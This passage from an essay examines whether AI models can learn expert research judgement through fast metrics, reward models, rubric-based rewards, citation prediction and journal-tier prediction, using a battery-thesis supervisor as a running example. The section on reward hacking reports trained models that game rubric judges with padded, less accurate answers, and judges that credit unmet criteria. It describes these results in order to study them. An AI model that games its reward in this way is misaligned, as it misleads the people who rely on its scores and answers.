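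The project does suggest a remedy for untried alternatives. When trying an option takes little enough effort, a team can gather evidence before it commits itself. Sumner had planned to impose stricter rules on the Zig code, but he decided to spend a week testing whether Claude could do the translation. He expected it to fail until most of the tests began to pass. Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concludes that programming languages increasingly no longer lock projects in.

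The team planning the new ordering system could also have AI agents build both the single program and the small services, then make the same fifty changes to each, such as adding a payment method or a second warehouse. Measuring how long the changes took and how many faults they introduced would give the team an early estimate of how easy each design is to change, which normally takes years to find out. However, the team would have to guess which changes the business will want, and code that agents can change easily may still be hard for people to understand.

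### When the standard changes

Sumner says that rewriting a large program has historically been a terrible idea, and that until very recently a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language. A model trained on the results of software projects up to 2024 would probably have learned to advise against the rewrite. If Sumner's decision was right, that advice was sound for decades and then became wrong because rewriting came to take less work.

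Similarly, METR says of its own study that maintainers may change what they accept as AI agents write and review more code. Research proposals also lose value over time, since the first explanation of why an electrolyte degrades may be worth far more than the tenth.

Training on recent verdicts would help, but it conflicts with the remedies for late and noisy outcomes. If a project's value takes five years to become clear, the most recent verdicts are about choices made five years ago. Averaging out the noise requires many projects, so the data has to go back even further. In a field that changes quickly, a developer may have to choose between a little relevant data and a lot of outdated data.

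This conflict is less severe when the reasons behind a good choice last longer than the choice itself. The advice "Don't rewrite a large program" is out of date, but the more general rule of weighing the work of a rewrite against the harm from the bugs still holds. A model that had learned the general rule could have reached the right answer in 2026 if it knew how much work a rewrite then took. Old outcomes could therefore still be useful for training if the model learns how good choices depend on circumstances, not just which choices used to be good. Noisy records make that harder, since many rules may fit them about equally well.

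### Where a fast metric exists

Some choices among approaches can be checked quickly, accurately and without dispute. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system he describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides one unit long. A program can measure any proposed arrangement almost instantly, and everyone agrees that a smaller outer hexagon is better.

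In a search like this, nobody has to judge in advance which approach is promising. The system can try a symmetrical arrangement, then a lopsided one, and keep whichever scores better. The score also measures how much better it is, so it can rank eight poor arrangements that would all fail a pass-or-fail test. If a strategy takes an hour to test, a developer could have a model propose eight, run and score each one, and apply GRPO as with the maths problem. The model would then learn which approaches to choose as well as how to carry them out.

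A system can find a good answer to one problem without learning to choose well in general. Wei compares AlphaEvolve's approach to overfitting a single problem, which is harmless when that problem is the only one anyone wants solved. To improve a model's judgement, a developer would need to train it on many problems and test it on new ones.

Premise 3 is therefore too broad if it covers every choice of approach. In Anthropic's test, for example, the model has to choose among many ways of making training code faster, and the computer can time the result. Machine learning has many such problems, because researchers can often try an idea on a small model in a few hours. The results might not hold for a larger model, but they still provide a score. Materials scientists have fewer such problems, because their experiments are much slower.

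The battery supervisor could use calculated conductivity as a fast metric and have a program search for the compound that scores highest. But picking that metric would already mean choosing the conductivity project, just as chemists have to specify a property for MatterGen. Trehan and Chopra make the same point about research in general, that people have to pick a direction before they have an objective a program can check. A developer could try to train a model to choose the metrics too, by rewarding it when a metric leads to better batteries, but that reward would take years to arrive.

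## Human ratings, rubrics and model judges as substitute rewards

The battery supervisor can read eight thesis proposals this afternoon and say which she prefers, though she can't yet know which will turn out best. Developers already turn opinions like hers into training scores. Premise 4 is that such substitute rewards lose the information that makes expert judgement valuable.

### Learning a score from comparisons

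People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a consistent mark. Developers therefore show raters pairs of answers, record their choices, and train a reward model to give each answer a score *r* that accounts for those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

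Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance.

Developers usually build the reward model by altering a language model to output a single number instead of the next word fragment. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose it scores the degradation proposal at 1.2 and the conductivity proposal at 0.2, which implies a 73% chance that the supervisor prefers the first. If she does, training widens the gap a little. If she prefers the second, training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, about 2.7 times as strongly (0.73 against 0.27). After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score proposals that no rater has seen, and GRPO can use those scores as rewards.

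As with other training on examples, raters don't have to explain their preferences, but something in the text must correlate with those preferences for a model to learn them. If supervisors prefer proposals by people who have evidently handled the material, the model can learn whatever wording distinguishes those proposals. Spangher and colleagues trained a model directly on people's choices, and it captured some of what rubrics missed, which is evidence that this happens.

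But the model may learn the wrong thing from the same choices. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons. The formula also gives each proposal a single score, which hides disagreement. If physicists all prefer the degradation project and battery companies all prefer the manufacturing one, a model trained on equal numbers of choices from each group will score the two projects about the same, even though neither group rates them equally.

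### Turning a rubric into a reward

Gunjal and colleagues instead write down what a good answer contains. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. For each question, a language model read the reference answer and wrote a rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. Under its rubric, the answer must use the standard formula, which gives a full dose of 780 milliequivalents, and must recommend starting with about 150. It should also explain why the first dose is only partial.

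Each criterion has a weight *w*: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 if it concerns avoiding a likely mistake. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether the answer meets each criterion (*c* = 1) or not (*c* = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

*R* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10, without fixed numerical weights. Gunjal and colleagues used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. Compared with training on ratings from a judge without a rubric, the single-rating version produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

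A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the judge had during training | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

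A rubric therefore helped even without a good answer to base it on, which is encouraging for judgement calls. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the models on HealthBench, so some of the gain may come from answers that suit that judge. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has answer keys, and the gain there was much smaller.

The version that left the judge to weigh the criteria did best overall. Like Collins's physicists, people may find it easier to list their reasons than to say how much each one counts, so rubric rewards may work better when nobody has to state how to combine the criteria.

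### Expert criteria, automatic checks and changing targets

Several papers from 2026 try to improve on this method. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a small model to reword questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewordings and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into four criteria. The criterion with the most weight was whether the rewording kept the meaning of the question. The team checked a judge model's scores against expert grades, then combined the judge model's scores with an automatic measure of how well the search had worked.

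With this reward, the search put a passage containing the answer in its top three results for 74.0% of questions, compared with 68.0% when the model was rewarded only for a hit. But the figure for the original questions was 71.9%, so the gain over leaving them unchanged was about two points. The rubric seems to have helped, because a model trained on the graded search measure alone did no better than the original questions. Interviews like these resemble the questioning that brought out neonatal nurses' unspoken cues. They can recover knowledge that experts can state when asked about a case, but the reward leaves out anything the experts could not explain about those 100 cases.

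In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rely less on the judge when training models to answer questions about images. When a criterion concerns something definite, such as a time or a number, a model extracts it from the answer and code compares it with the correct value. A judge handles the other criteria, and failing an essential one reduces the reward to zero. The resulting models' average score over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than that of models trained only on checked final answers, depending on the training data. Code could also check parts of a thesis proposal, such as whether the cited papers exist, but supervisors seldom reject a project for that reason.

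*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to matters of taste because it trains models to write short fiction. For each prompt, the model writes eight stories. A frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on a stated criterion, and each story's reward is the share of the other stories it beats. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion always gets half the weight.

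Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, against 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. Introducing the criteria in random orders worked at least as well on that benchmark as teaching the basics of storytelling first, so the benefit seems to come from changing the target during training rather than from starting with the basics.

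### A proposal that satisfies every line

Stories are complete when the judge reads them, whereas a research proposal describes work that nobody has done. Suppose the battery supervisor writes this rubric for thesis proposals, with weights like those that Gunjal and colleagues used:

1. The proposal asks a specific question that its experiments can answer (1.0).
2. It cites the closest published work and identifies a gap (1.0).
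3. It describes its methods and controls in enough detail for another laboratory to follow (0.7).
4. One student can finish the work in four years with the equipment available (0.7).
5. It names the main risks and gives a fallback for each (0.3).

A model responds with a plan to study a familiar family of electrolytes in which one element can partly replace another. The student will make 24 versions with different proportions of the two elements, measure the conductivity of each at five temperatures, and identify which proportion conducts best. Nobody has published the whole series. The laboratory has the furnace and instruments needed, and the plan includes controls and steps to take if a sample is impure or an instrument breaks down. The plan meets all five criteria, so its reward is 3.7/3.7, or 1.

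The supervisor turns it down in a minute. This family already conducts well enough for a battery, and its real problem is that it degrades where it touches the electrode. The gap in the literature remains because nobody needs the answer. She also suspects two larger groups will have measured most of the series before her student finishes.

She could add a sixth line: "The result would change what other groups do." But applying that line takes knowledge of the field, and the judge model would have to make most of the judgement that the supervisor was making. A capable judge model might have learned from published papers that degradation is the bottleneck, but it is much less likely to have learned what the two larger groups are planning. A rubric reward can therefore draw on knowledge that isn't in the rubric, but only if the judge model already has it.

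### Choosing without giving a reason

Chen and colleagues define a rubric as containing explicit criteria written in ordinary language, so it leaves out any reason the supervisor can't put into words. Her choice between two proposals can still reflect that reason. Comparisons therefore look like the better way to train a machine on tacit knowledge.

However, each unexplained choice reveals very little. Motwani and colleagues calculate that when two answers are closely matched and the overall verdict depends equally on *K* criteria, the verdict provides about 1/*K*² as much statistical information about one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. For five criteria, this is 1/25. If a supervisor gives a reason, such as "this one, because the other topic is crowded", a developer could need far fewer of her choices, which matters when experts have little time.

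Motwani and colleagues' own method is a compromise in which they name a criterion but ask only which story does better on it. Their results suggest that comparisons help most when a criterion is vague. When they replaced comparisons with absolute marks, the win rate in fiction fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. On HealthBench, the improvement over the original model fell only from 14.6% to 13.4%. They think the drop was smaller there because HealthBench's criteria, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment, are easier to mark.

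Experienced researchers could compare proposals in the same way on a criterion such as "importance to the field". Their comparisons could capture what they know about importance without requiring them to define it. These comparisons would still miss anything outside the criteria, so a developer might also ask the researchers which proposal is better overall.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

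A score that sorts ordinary proposals well may stop working once a model trains against it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but a bias, such as one towards long answers, favours the same feature every time. Training will increase whatever raises the score most easily. Good proposals may normally cite more papers than bad ones, but a model rewarded for citations can add them without improving its ideas.

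Over-optimisation means training against such a proxy so much that its score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the classic study in 2022. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that training against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers the score from a "gold" reward model, which stands in for true quality.

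Rubrics with model judges have the same weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly counted as met. With GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Typical mistakes included giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion and treating a claim as stated when the answer only implied it.

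Using the stronger judge for training did not solve the whole problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues did this, other judges that had the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of this problem to adding up points across criteria. In medical advice, a correct decision to send someone to hospital may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, though the reminder is far easier to produce. Before training, naming an extra item in an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Training then raised a small model's score on detailed checklists from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0.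 When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The supervisor's rubric has this fault too. If she adds her sixth line with a weight of 1.0, the pointless conductivity proposal earns 3.7 out of 4.7, or 79%. So does a proposal to solve the degradation problem that lacks controls and fallbacks. GRPO would treat the two as equally good, although she could easily get the student to add controls to the second and could not fix the first.

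One remedy is to group criteria and give credit only when an answer meets all the criteria in a group. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. A fuller version, which also specified serious failures that cancel a group's credit, reached 36.8, well below the untrained model's 54.1. The damage also depends on the subject, since in writing and dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the model trained on the ordinary sum to the untrained one. Language models did all this grading, so the scores show how well the answers met the physicians' criteria as judged by a model rather than a physician.

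Developers can also stop early or keep changing the target. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time, overall story quality improved for about 100 steps and then declined, even though the stories kept getting better on that criterion. They therefore introduce a new criterion every 100 steps. When they also left out random criteria during training, the share of comparisons won rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one fiction benchmark but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

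A developer needs some other measure of quality to know when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the same answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one, and checking whether the scores diverge. A constant bias in either judge can't cause divergence, since it would shift that judge's scores by the same amount throughout. A developer can find a stronger judge for medical answers or ask physicians. For research proposals, the best available check is probably a panel of experienced researchers, who often disagree. A model could learn to write proposals that appeal to such a panel, and it might be years before anyone noticed that the research was no better.

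### Whether judging is easier than producing

Defenders of substitute rewards reply that a judge doesn't need to be able to do the work it judges. Many people can recognise a good story that they couldn't have written. If the same is true of a language model, it can write several stories, pick the best and learn from its own choices.

Motwani and colleagues tested this by having models write several stories and choose their favourites. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, and its preference grew stronger as the models had more stories to choose from. A model with 8 billion internal numbers gained more from choosing than one with 4 billion. For a choice between two answers, the expected gain over picking at random is the average of

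|Δ| × (*q* − ½)

where Δ is the difference in quality between the answers and *q* is the judge's chance of picking the better one. The gain disappears if all the answers are equally good or if the judge does no better than chance. If the judge tends to pick the worse answer, which can happen after training has found its weaknesses, the model learns to do worse.

By this formula, a judge that is right 70% of the time gains 0.20 of the difference in quality. Among highly rated NIH grants, reviewers' scores identified the more-cited grant about 54% of the time, and a judge with that accuracy would gain only roughly 0.04. Training could still make slow progress if the judge's errors were random, but not if they consistently favoured fashionable topics.

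Fiction is also a favourable case because the judge can read the whole story, whereas someone reviewing a proposal has less information to judge from. Motwani and colleagues cite a kappa of about 0.6 for agreement between expert raters of creative writing, while the average for journal reviewers was 0.17. The two figures come from different kinds of study and aren't strictly comparable.

Some decisions involve only judging, with nothing to produce, as when the supervisor chooses among three projects already on her desk. A model making the same choice gains nothing from the fact that judging a project is easier than inventing one.

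When a model writes its own proposals, judging them is easier than writing them if the faults are visible in the text. A reviewer can spot a missing control, or a project that would take ten years, more easily than a student can write a plan without such faults. This fits the finding that NeurIPS reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones.

Judging also becomes easier once somebody has done part of the work, such as a pilot of each thesis project. Verdicts made then could provide a better reward for the original choice, but someone would have to pay for all the pilots, including those for projects the supervisor drops.

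## Training models on a field's citations and publication decisions

A developer who wants expert opinions as a training signal can sometimes use judgements that experts have already made. Researchers judge each other's work whenever they cite a paper, and editors do so whenever they accept one. The community's record of these judgements includes citations, review scores and which journal accepted which paper. It is easy to collect and goes back decades. Premise 4 implies that a model trained on this record would still lack the judgement that produced it.

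### Learning to predict citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, turned citations into a training score. They defend this with the philosopher David Hume's idea that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations fit this description only loosely, since anyone who publishes can cite.

They started with 2.1 million arXiv papers published up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

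For each pair, a language model read the titles, abstracts and publication dates, wrote out its reasoning and predicted which paper had more citations. GRPO then rewarded correct answers, as it would for maths problems. A program can check the answers instantly because researchers have already produced the citations over several years. This gets round premise 3 for predicting citations, but not for judging the value of the work.

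The test presents each pair of papers twice, in opposite orders, and the model must be right both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first paper would score zero. The smallest model in the study started at 5.3%, far below guessing, so it must have favoured one position. It reached 61.9% after training, but much of that gain probably came from losing this bias.

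The best judge was trained from Qwen3-30B, an open model, and training raised its score from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. The difference is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could be chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%), and the trained judge did better in physics (81.2% against 77.4%), where it had by far the most examples. So a strong general model could already do nearly as well without this training, although it may have memorised how some of the older papers fared.

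The test pairs were also easier than many real choices. The papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count, so a paper with 64 citations could be paired with one that had 32 but not one that had 50. The battery supervisor has already discarded the obviously poor projects, and the remaining three may be much closer to each other than the papers in these pairs were.

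### What the judge learned

Tong and colleagues tried the same judge on several other kinds of material.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cited paper, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More cited paper, published in 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| More cited paper, published September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
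| More cited biology preprint | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Higher review score at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The papers from late 2025 are the strongest evidence that the judge wasn't relying on memory, because they appeared after the release of the model it was built on. But Tong and colleagues counted the citations on 22 July 2026, when these papers had been out for less than 11 months, so the result shows that the judge can predict early popularity from a title and an abstract.

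To test whether this skill carries over between fields, they trained another version only on computer science. Its accuracy in physics rose by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 for the judge trained on every field. Some of what the models learned therefore applies across fields, but most of the gain in physics depended on physics examples, or perhaps just on more examples.

The result for review scores is less impressive than it looks beside the finding that NeurIPS reviewers' scores hardly predicted citations among accepted papers. Tong and colleagues drew the ICLR pairs only from submissions in the top and bottom 10% of ratings, after removing those whose reviewers disagreed most or felt least sure. The median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The test shows that the judge can tell papers reviewers rated very highly from those they rated very poorly, but it provides little evidence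 about papers in the middle, where reviewers themselves struggle.

The measure of online attention came from Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions in news reports, blogs, policy documents and social media. It does not measure quality, so the judge's success on it suggests that the judge partly learned which work gets noticed.

The judge may have learned to recognise prestige. It was not given the authors' names, but a paper's topic or writing might still signal that it came from a famous laboratory. Tong and colleagues therefore built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter, and another 245 pairs with closely matched topics. On these two sets, training raised the accuracy of the 4B and 30B judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points, compared with 19.2 and 13.0 points on the main test. So prestige and topic may explain some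 of what the judges learned, but not all of it. Neither set controls for the journal or conference where each paper appeared, which can itself attract citations.

### Papers that a field recognises late

Citations can also give the wrong answer because someone counted them too soon. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the sum of the citations it can expect in every year after publication:

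*I* = E[*c*₁] + E[*c*₂] + E[*c*₃] + …

Here *c*ₜ is the number of new citations in year *t*, and E means the expected value. But the training labels depend only on the citations so far.

Suppose one paper gets 40 citations in its first year, then 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1. A second gets 2, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The first leads by 75 to 30 after four years, a gap wide enough for the main test, but the second leads by 126 to 78 after six. A model trained on the four-year counts would have learned to prefer the paper that had fewer citations two years later.

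Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become highly influential after a slow start, and suggest modelling how citations grow over time. They don't estimate how often their labels are wrong for this reason. If such papers are rare, a judge could get every one of them wrong and still score over 80%. Training only on older papers would avoid most of the problem, but the judge would then reflect outdated standards.

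### Rewarding ideas for their predicted citations

A judge of finished papers can help someone choose among ideas only if it can also judge ideas accurately. Tong and colleagues used their smaller 4B judge, which had scored 77.3% on the main test, to train an idea generator. It read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote eight follow-up ideas, each as the title and abstract of an imagined paper. The judge compared the eight in pairs, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won, as in Motwani and colleagues' training on short stories.

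They then compared the trained generator's ideas with those of the original model on 200 new papers. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which idea would get more citations. The larger generator won 81.5% of the time. It won an average of 54.2% of the time against the three voting models' own ideas, up from 30.3% before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro.

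Most of this improvement did not depend on citations. When an untrained version of the 4B model supplied the rewards, the resulting generator still won 73.0% of comparisons with the original. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement, so the untrained judge accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points gained. The citation training added 8.5 points, or 12.5 on papers published after the training period. This is evidence that citations contain information useful for ranking ideas, at least as measured by the three models' votes.

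Nobody carried out any of the ideas. Tong and colleagues checked the three-model vote on their citation test, where it picked the more cited paper 84.4% of the time, but those were finished papers with real results and a wide gap in citations. The judge also learned from abstracts that mostly report findings, whereas the generator writes abstracts for work that doesn't exist. The generator can make an idea look better by promising more, and neither the judge nor the three voting models can check the promise, which is the kind of weakness that leads to over-optimisation.

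One of their examples starts from a paper on whether training with verifiable rewards can give a model abilities it didn't already have. The generator proposes a bonus for attempts that differ from what the original model usually produces but still have high potential. Its reasoning suggests measuring that potential with "maybe a confidence threshold". The idea depends on this measurement, so an experienced researcher would probably want to know how to make it before assigning the project to a student.

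### Learning from journals instead of citations

Gong and colleagues train models on a journal's decision to accept an article, which is on record as soon as the article appears. They think citations are the wrong record to learn from because citations take years to accumulate, depend partly on the standing of the journal and the authors, and aren't available to reviewers when they decide what to accept.

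They worked in eight social sciences and had experts sort each field's journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, the authors and the journal. One pitch was about whether employers think less of applicants who list video gaming on a résumé than of those who list volleyball. The fine-tuned models then predicted the tier of the journal that published each article. Every test article appeared after June 2025, and none was among the training examples.

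Guessing would score 25%. The best model in each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. Training three models in all eight fields cost about $80 in fees and took 72 hours of processor time. In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 editors and editorial board members, along with 174 junior researchers, and tested 11 frontier models, the most capable general models available in March 2026.

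| Who or what judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of the editors | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of the junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 40.3% |
| Average editor | 36.2% |
| Average junior researcher | 31.7% |
| Average frontier model without fine-tuning | 31.1% |

The editors' figure covers 89 of the 120 pitches because the majority votes leave out ties. Gong and colleagues tested a newer general model, GPT-5.5, in May 2026, and it did no better, scoring 27.1%.

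These results count against premise 4. They suggest that a small model can learn something from the record that editors could not reproduce when asked, and that no frontier model showed without training. But it is less clear that what it learns is better judgement.

### Whether the model judged better than the editors

Editors rated the quality of each idea, but their ratings were scored against the tier of the journal that published it. An editor who correctly rated an idea as weak would be marked wrong if it had appeared in a prestigious journal. The model had also seen 4,479 examples labelled by journal tier, while the editors had seen none. Only about three editors rated each pitch, and the median editor spent less than two minutes on each one.

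The editors agreed much more about the order of the pitches than about their tiers. Their agreement, on measures like Cohen's kappa, was 0.047 when only identical ratings counted and 0.307 when near misses received partial credit. Gong and colleagues conclude that editors shared a rough sense of quality but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

Frontier models also had trouble with the boundaries between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest tier. When Gong and colleagues instead showed models two pitches and asked which was better, the gap between fine-tuned and frontier models almost closed. GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 76.0% of 300 pairs before fine-tuning and 84.3% after, compared with 78.7% for GPT-5.2 and 77.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

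Guessing would get half of these pairs right, so untuned models had already learned a good deal about what journals prefer, presumably from ordinary text. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score by a further eight points. The gap on the four-tier test is far larger, and much of it therefore comes from learning where the tiers begin and end. That is of little use to the supervisor, who needs to know which of three projects is best, not which journals would take them. Gong and colleagues didn't give editors the pairwise test, so the study doesn't show that the model ranks ideas better than editors do.

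The results for people also cast some doubt on premise 2. Neither an editor's career stage nor familiarity with the topic predicted accuracy, and junior researchers did about as well as editors when Gong and colleagues compared panels of equal size. The test therefore gave no evidence that years in a community improve judgement, but with a noisy answer key and eight pitches per editor, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

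People and models might still do better together. On 77.5% of the 89 pitches without a tie, at least one of the editors' majority and a pair of fine-tuned models was right. But that figure would be about 77% if their errors were unrelated, and someone would have to know which to believe when they disagreed.

### Recognising an idea or recognising a journal

Each pitch gets its tier from the journal that published the article, and journals specialise. In management, every pitch from *Leadership Quarterly* counts as fair and every pitch from *Strategic Management Journal* counts as exceptional. The training and test articles came from the same 19 journals, so a model could learn that pitches about corporate strategy tend to be exceptional and pitches about leadership tend to be fair, without judging any of the ideas.

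Other fields offer similar shortcuts. The lowest tier includes journals whose main subject lies outside the field, and the sociology list contains journals of tourism and hospitality, so a model might score well by giving low ratings to any paper on those topics.

Gong and colleagues argue that surface cues can't explain their results, because untuned models scored close to chance even though they had probably read about journal rankings. But an untuned model has no examples of which topics go with which tier. They also tried a prompt that named lists of journals, but excluded it from the main comparison because it let frontier models match pitches to journals by topic and style instead of evaluating the idea. Fine-tuning could teach the same shortcut without any mention of a journal. However, frontier models given this prompt did not come close to the fine-tuned ones, so the shortcut can't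 be very easy to use without examples.

Gong and colleagues say they removed the methods from the pitches, but the sample pitches in their supplement still describe a two-by-two experiment and a three-wave survey of employees and their partners. A model could learn from such details that top journals favour certain designs. That would be useful for a student to know, but it isn't the same as knowing which questions are worth asking.

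When the researchers cut the pitches to two or three sentences, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model evidently depended on details in the longer text. The larger one did not, but it could still have relied on the topic, which even a short pitch reveals. Models trained on management did poorly in the other seven fields, where GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% and the smaller models about 33%. This would be expected if they had learned about particular journals, but also if judgement is specific to a field, as Collins would say.

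Researchers could separate these explanations by leaving whole journals out of the training data. A model that had never seen an article from *Strategic Management Journal* could not have learned that the journal's topics belong in the top tier. If it still placed the journal's articles correctly, there would be much stronger evidence that it was judging ideas.

### Does written reasoning get in the way?

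Gong and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before naming a tier. These models scored 40.3%, while models fine-tuned to name the tier directly scored 55.0% to 59.2%. The researchers take this as a sign that the skill is tacit, and suggest that a model may learn a judgement better from examples than from arguments if people can't break it into steps. They cite psychological research in which people made worse choices after analysing their reasons. GPT-5.5 also scored slightly lower with extended reasoning (31.2%) than without it (32.3%), over 1,520 pitches from all eight fields.

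This interpretation is possible, but the two methods also differed in other ways. They used different starting models, and Gong and colleagues scored them differently. They scored a fine-tuned model on its most probable label, but for the reasoning model they sampled eight answers and averaged the scores. If a model assigns 40% probability to the right tier and 20% to each of the others, it scores 100% under the first scoring rule and 40% on average under the second.

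The reward may also have encouraged caution. The exact tier earned 1, a neighbouring tier earned 0.3, and anything further away earned nothing. If the four tiers are equally common, a model that always answers "strong" earns 0.40 on average (¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.3), while one that always answers "exceptional" earns 0.325. An unsure model would do best by choosing a middle tier, although the test gives no credit for near misses.

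Tong and colleagues' judge is evidence against a general conflict between reasoning and taste, because it also learned by reinforcement, wrote out its reasoning, and improved by 13 points. It had about 160 times as many examples, though, and only had to choose between two papers. The result shows that a model can learn from a community's record through reinforcement learning with written reasoning. It doesn't prove that the model's judgement can be put into words, since its written reasons may not determine its answer.

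Reasoning might also fail to help for a simpler reason, which is that the answer is partly arbitrary. A model can't work out from the merits of a pitch that *Leadership Quarterly* belongs in the third tier rather than the second. It has to learn that convention from examples or be told. So even if reasoning doesn't help with a task, the task may not require a deep skill that nobody can articulate.

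### Unusual ideas and changing standards

Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. If reviewers tend to mark down unusual ideas, top journals will publish fewer unusual articles than their quality warrants, and a model trained on journal tiers will learn to mark down pitches for being unusual. Averaging across reviewers would not remove this bias, just as it would not remove their shared liking for fashionable topics.

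Neither Gong and colleagues nor Tong and colleagues measured how their models treat unusual work, so it is unclear how serious this problem is. They could test for it by collecting articles that several journals rejected but the field later valued, then checking whether the models also reject them. A model could learn little about such cases from either training set, because one includes only articles that journals accepted and the other only papers that researchers posted.

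The bias would matter more if journals used the models as Gong and colleagues propose. They want a model to fast-track or reject the pitches it is most sure about and leave the rest to people. The models' confidence is a useful guide to their accuracy. On the 10% of pitches where they were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time on average, while the editors' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. But a model's confidence is about which tier the field would choose. If the field reliably underrates a certain kind of idea, the model can reject a good idea of that kind while being confident and correct about its tier.

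Standards also change. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, against 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The model trained on older articles predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often, and Gong and colleagues conclude that standards have risen but the underlying signal has persisted. The gap may slightly overstate the effect of age, because the older training set was also smaller (3,368 examples against 4,479).

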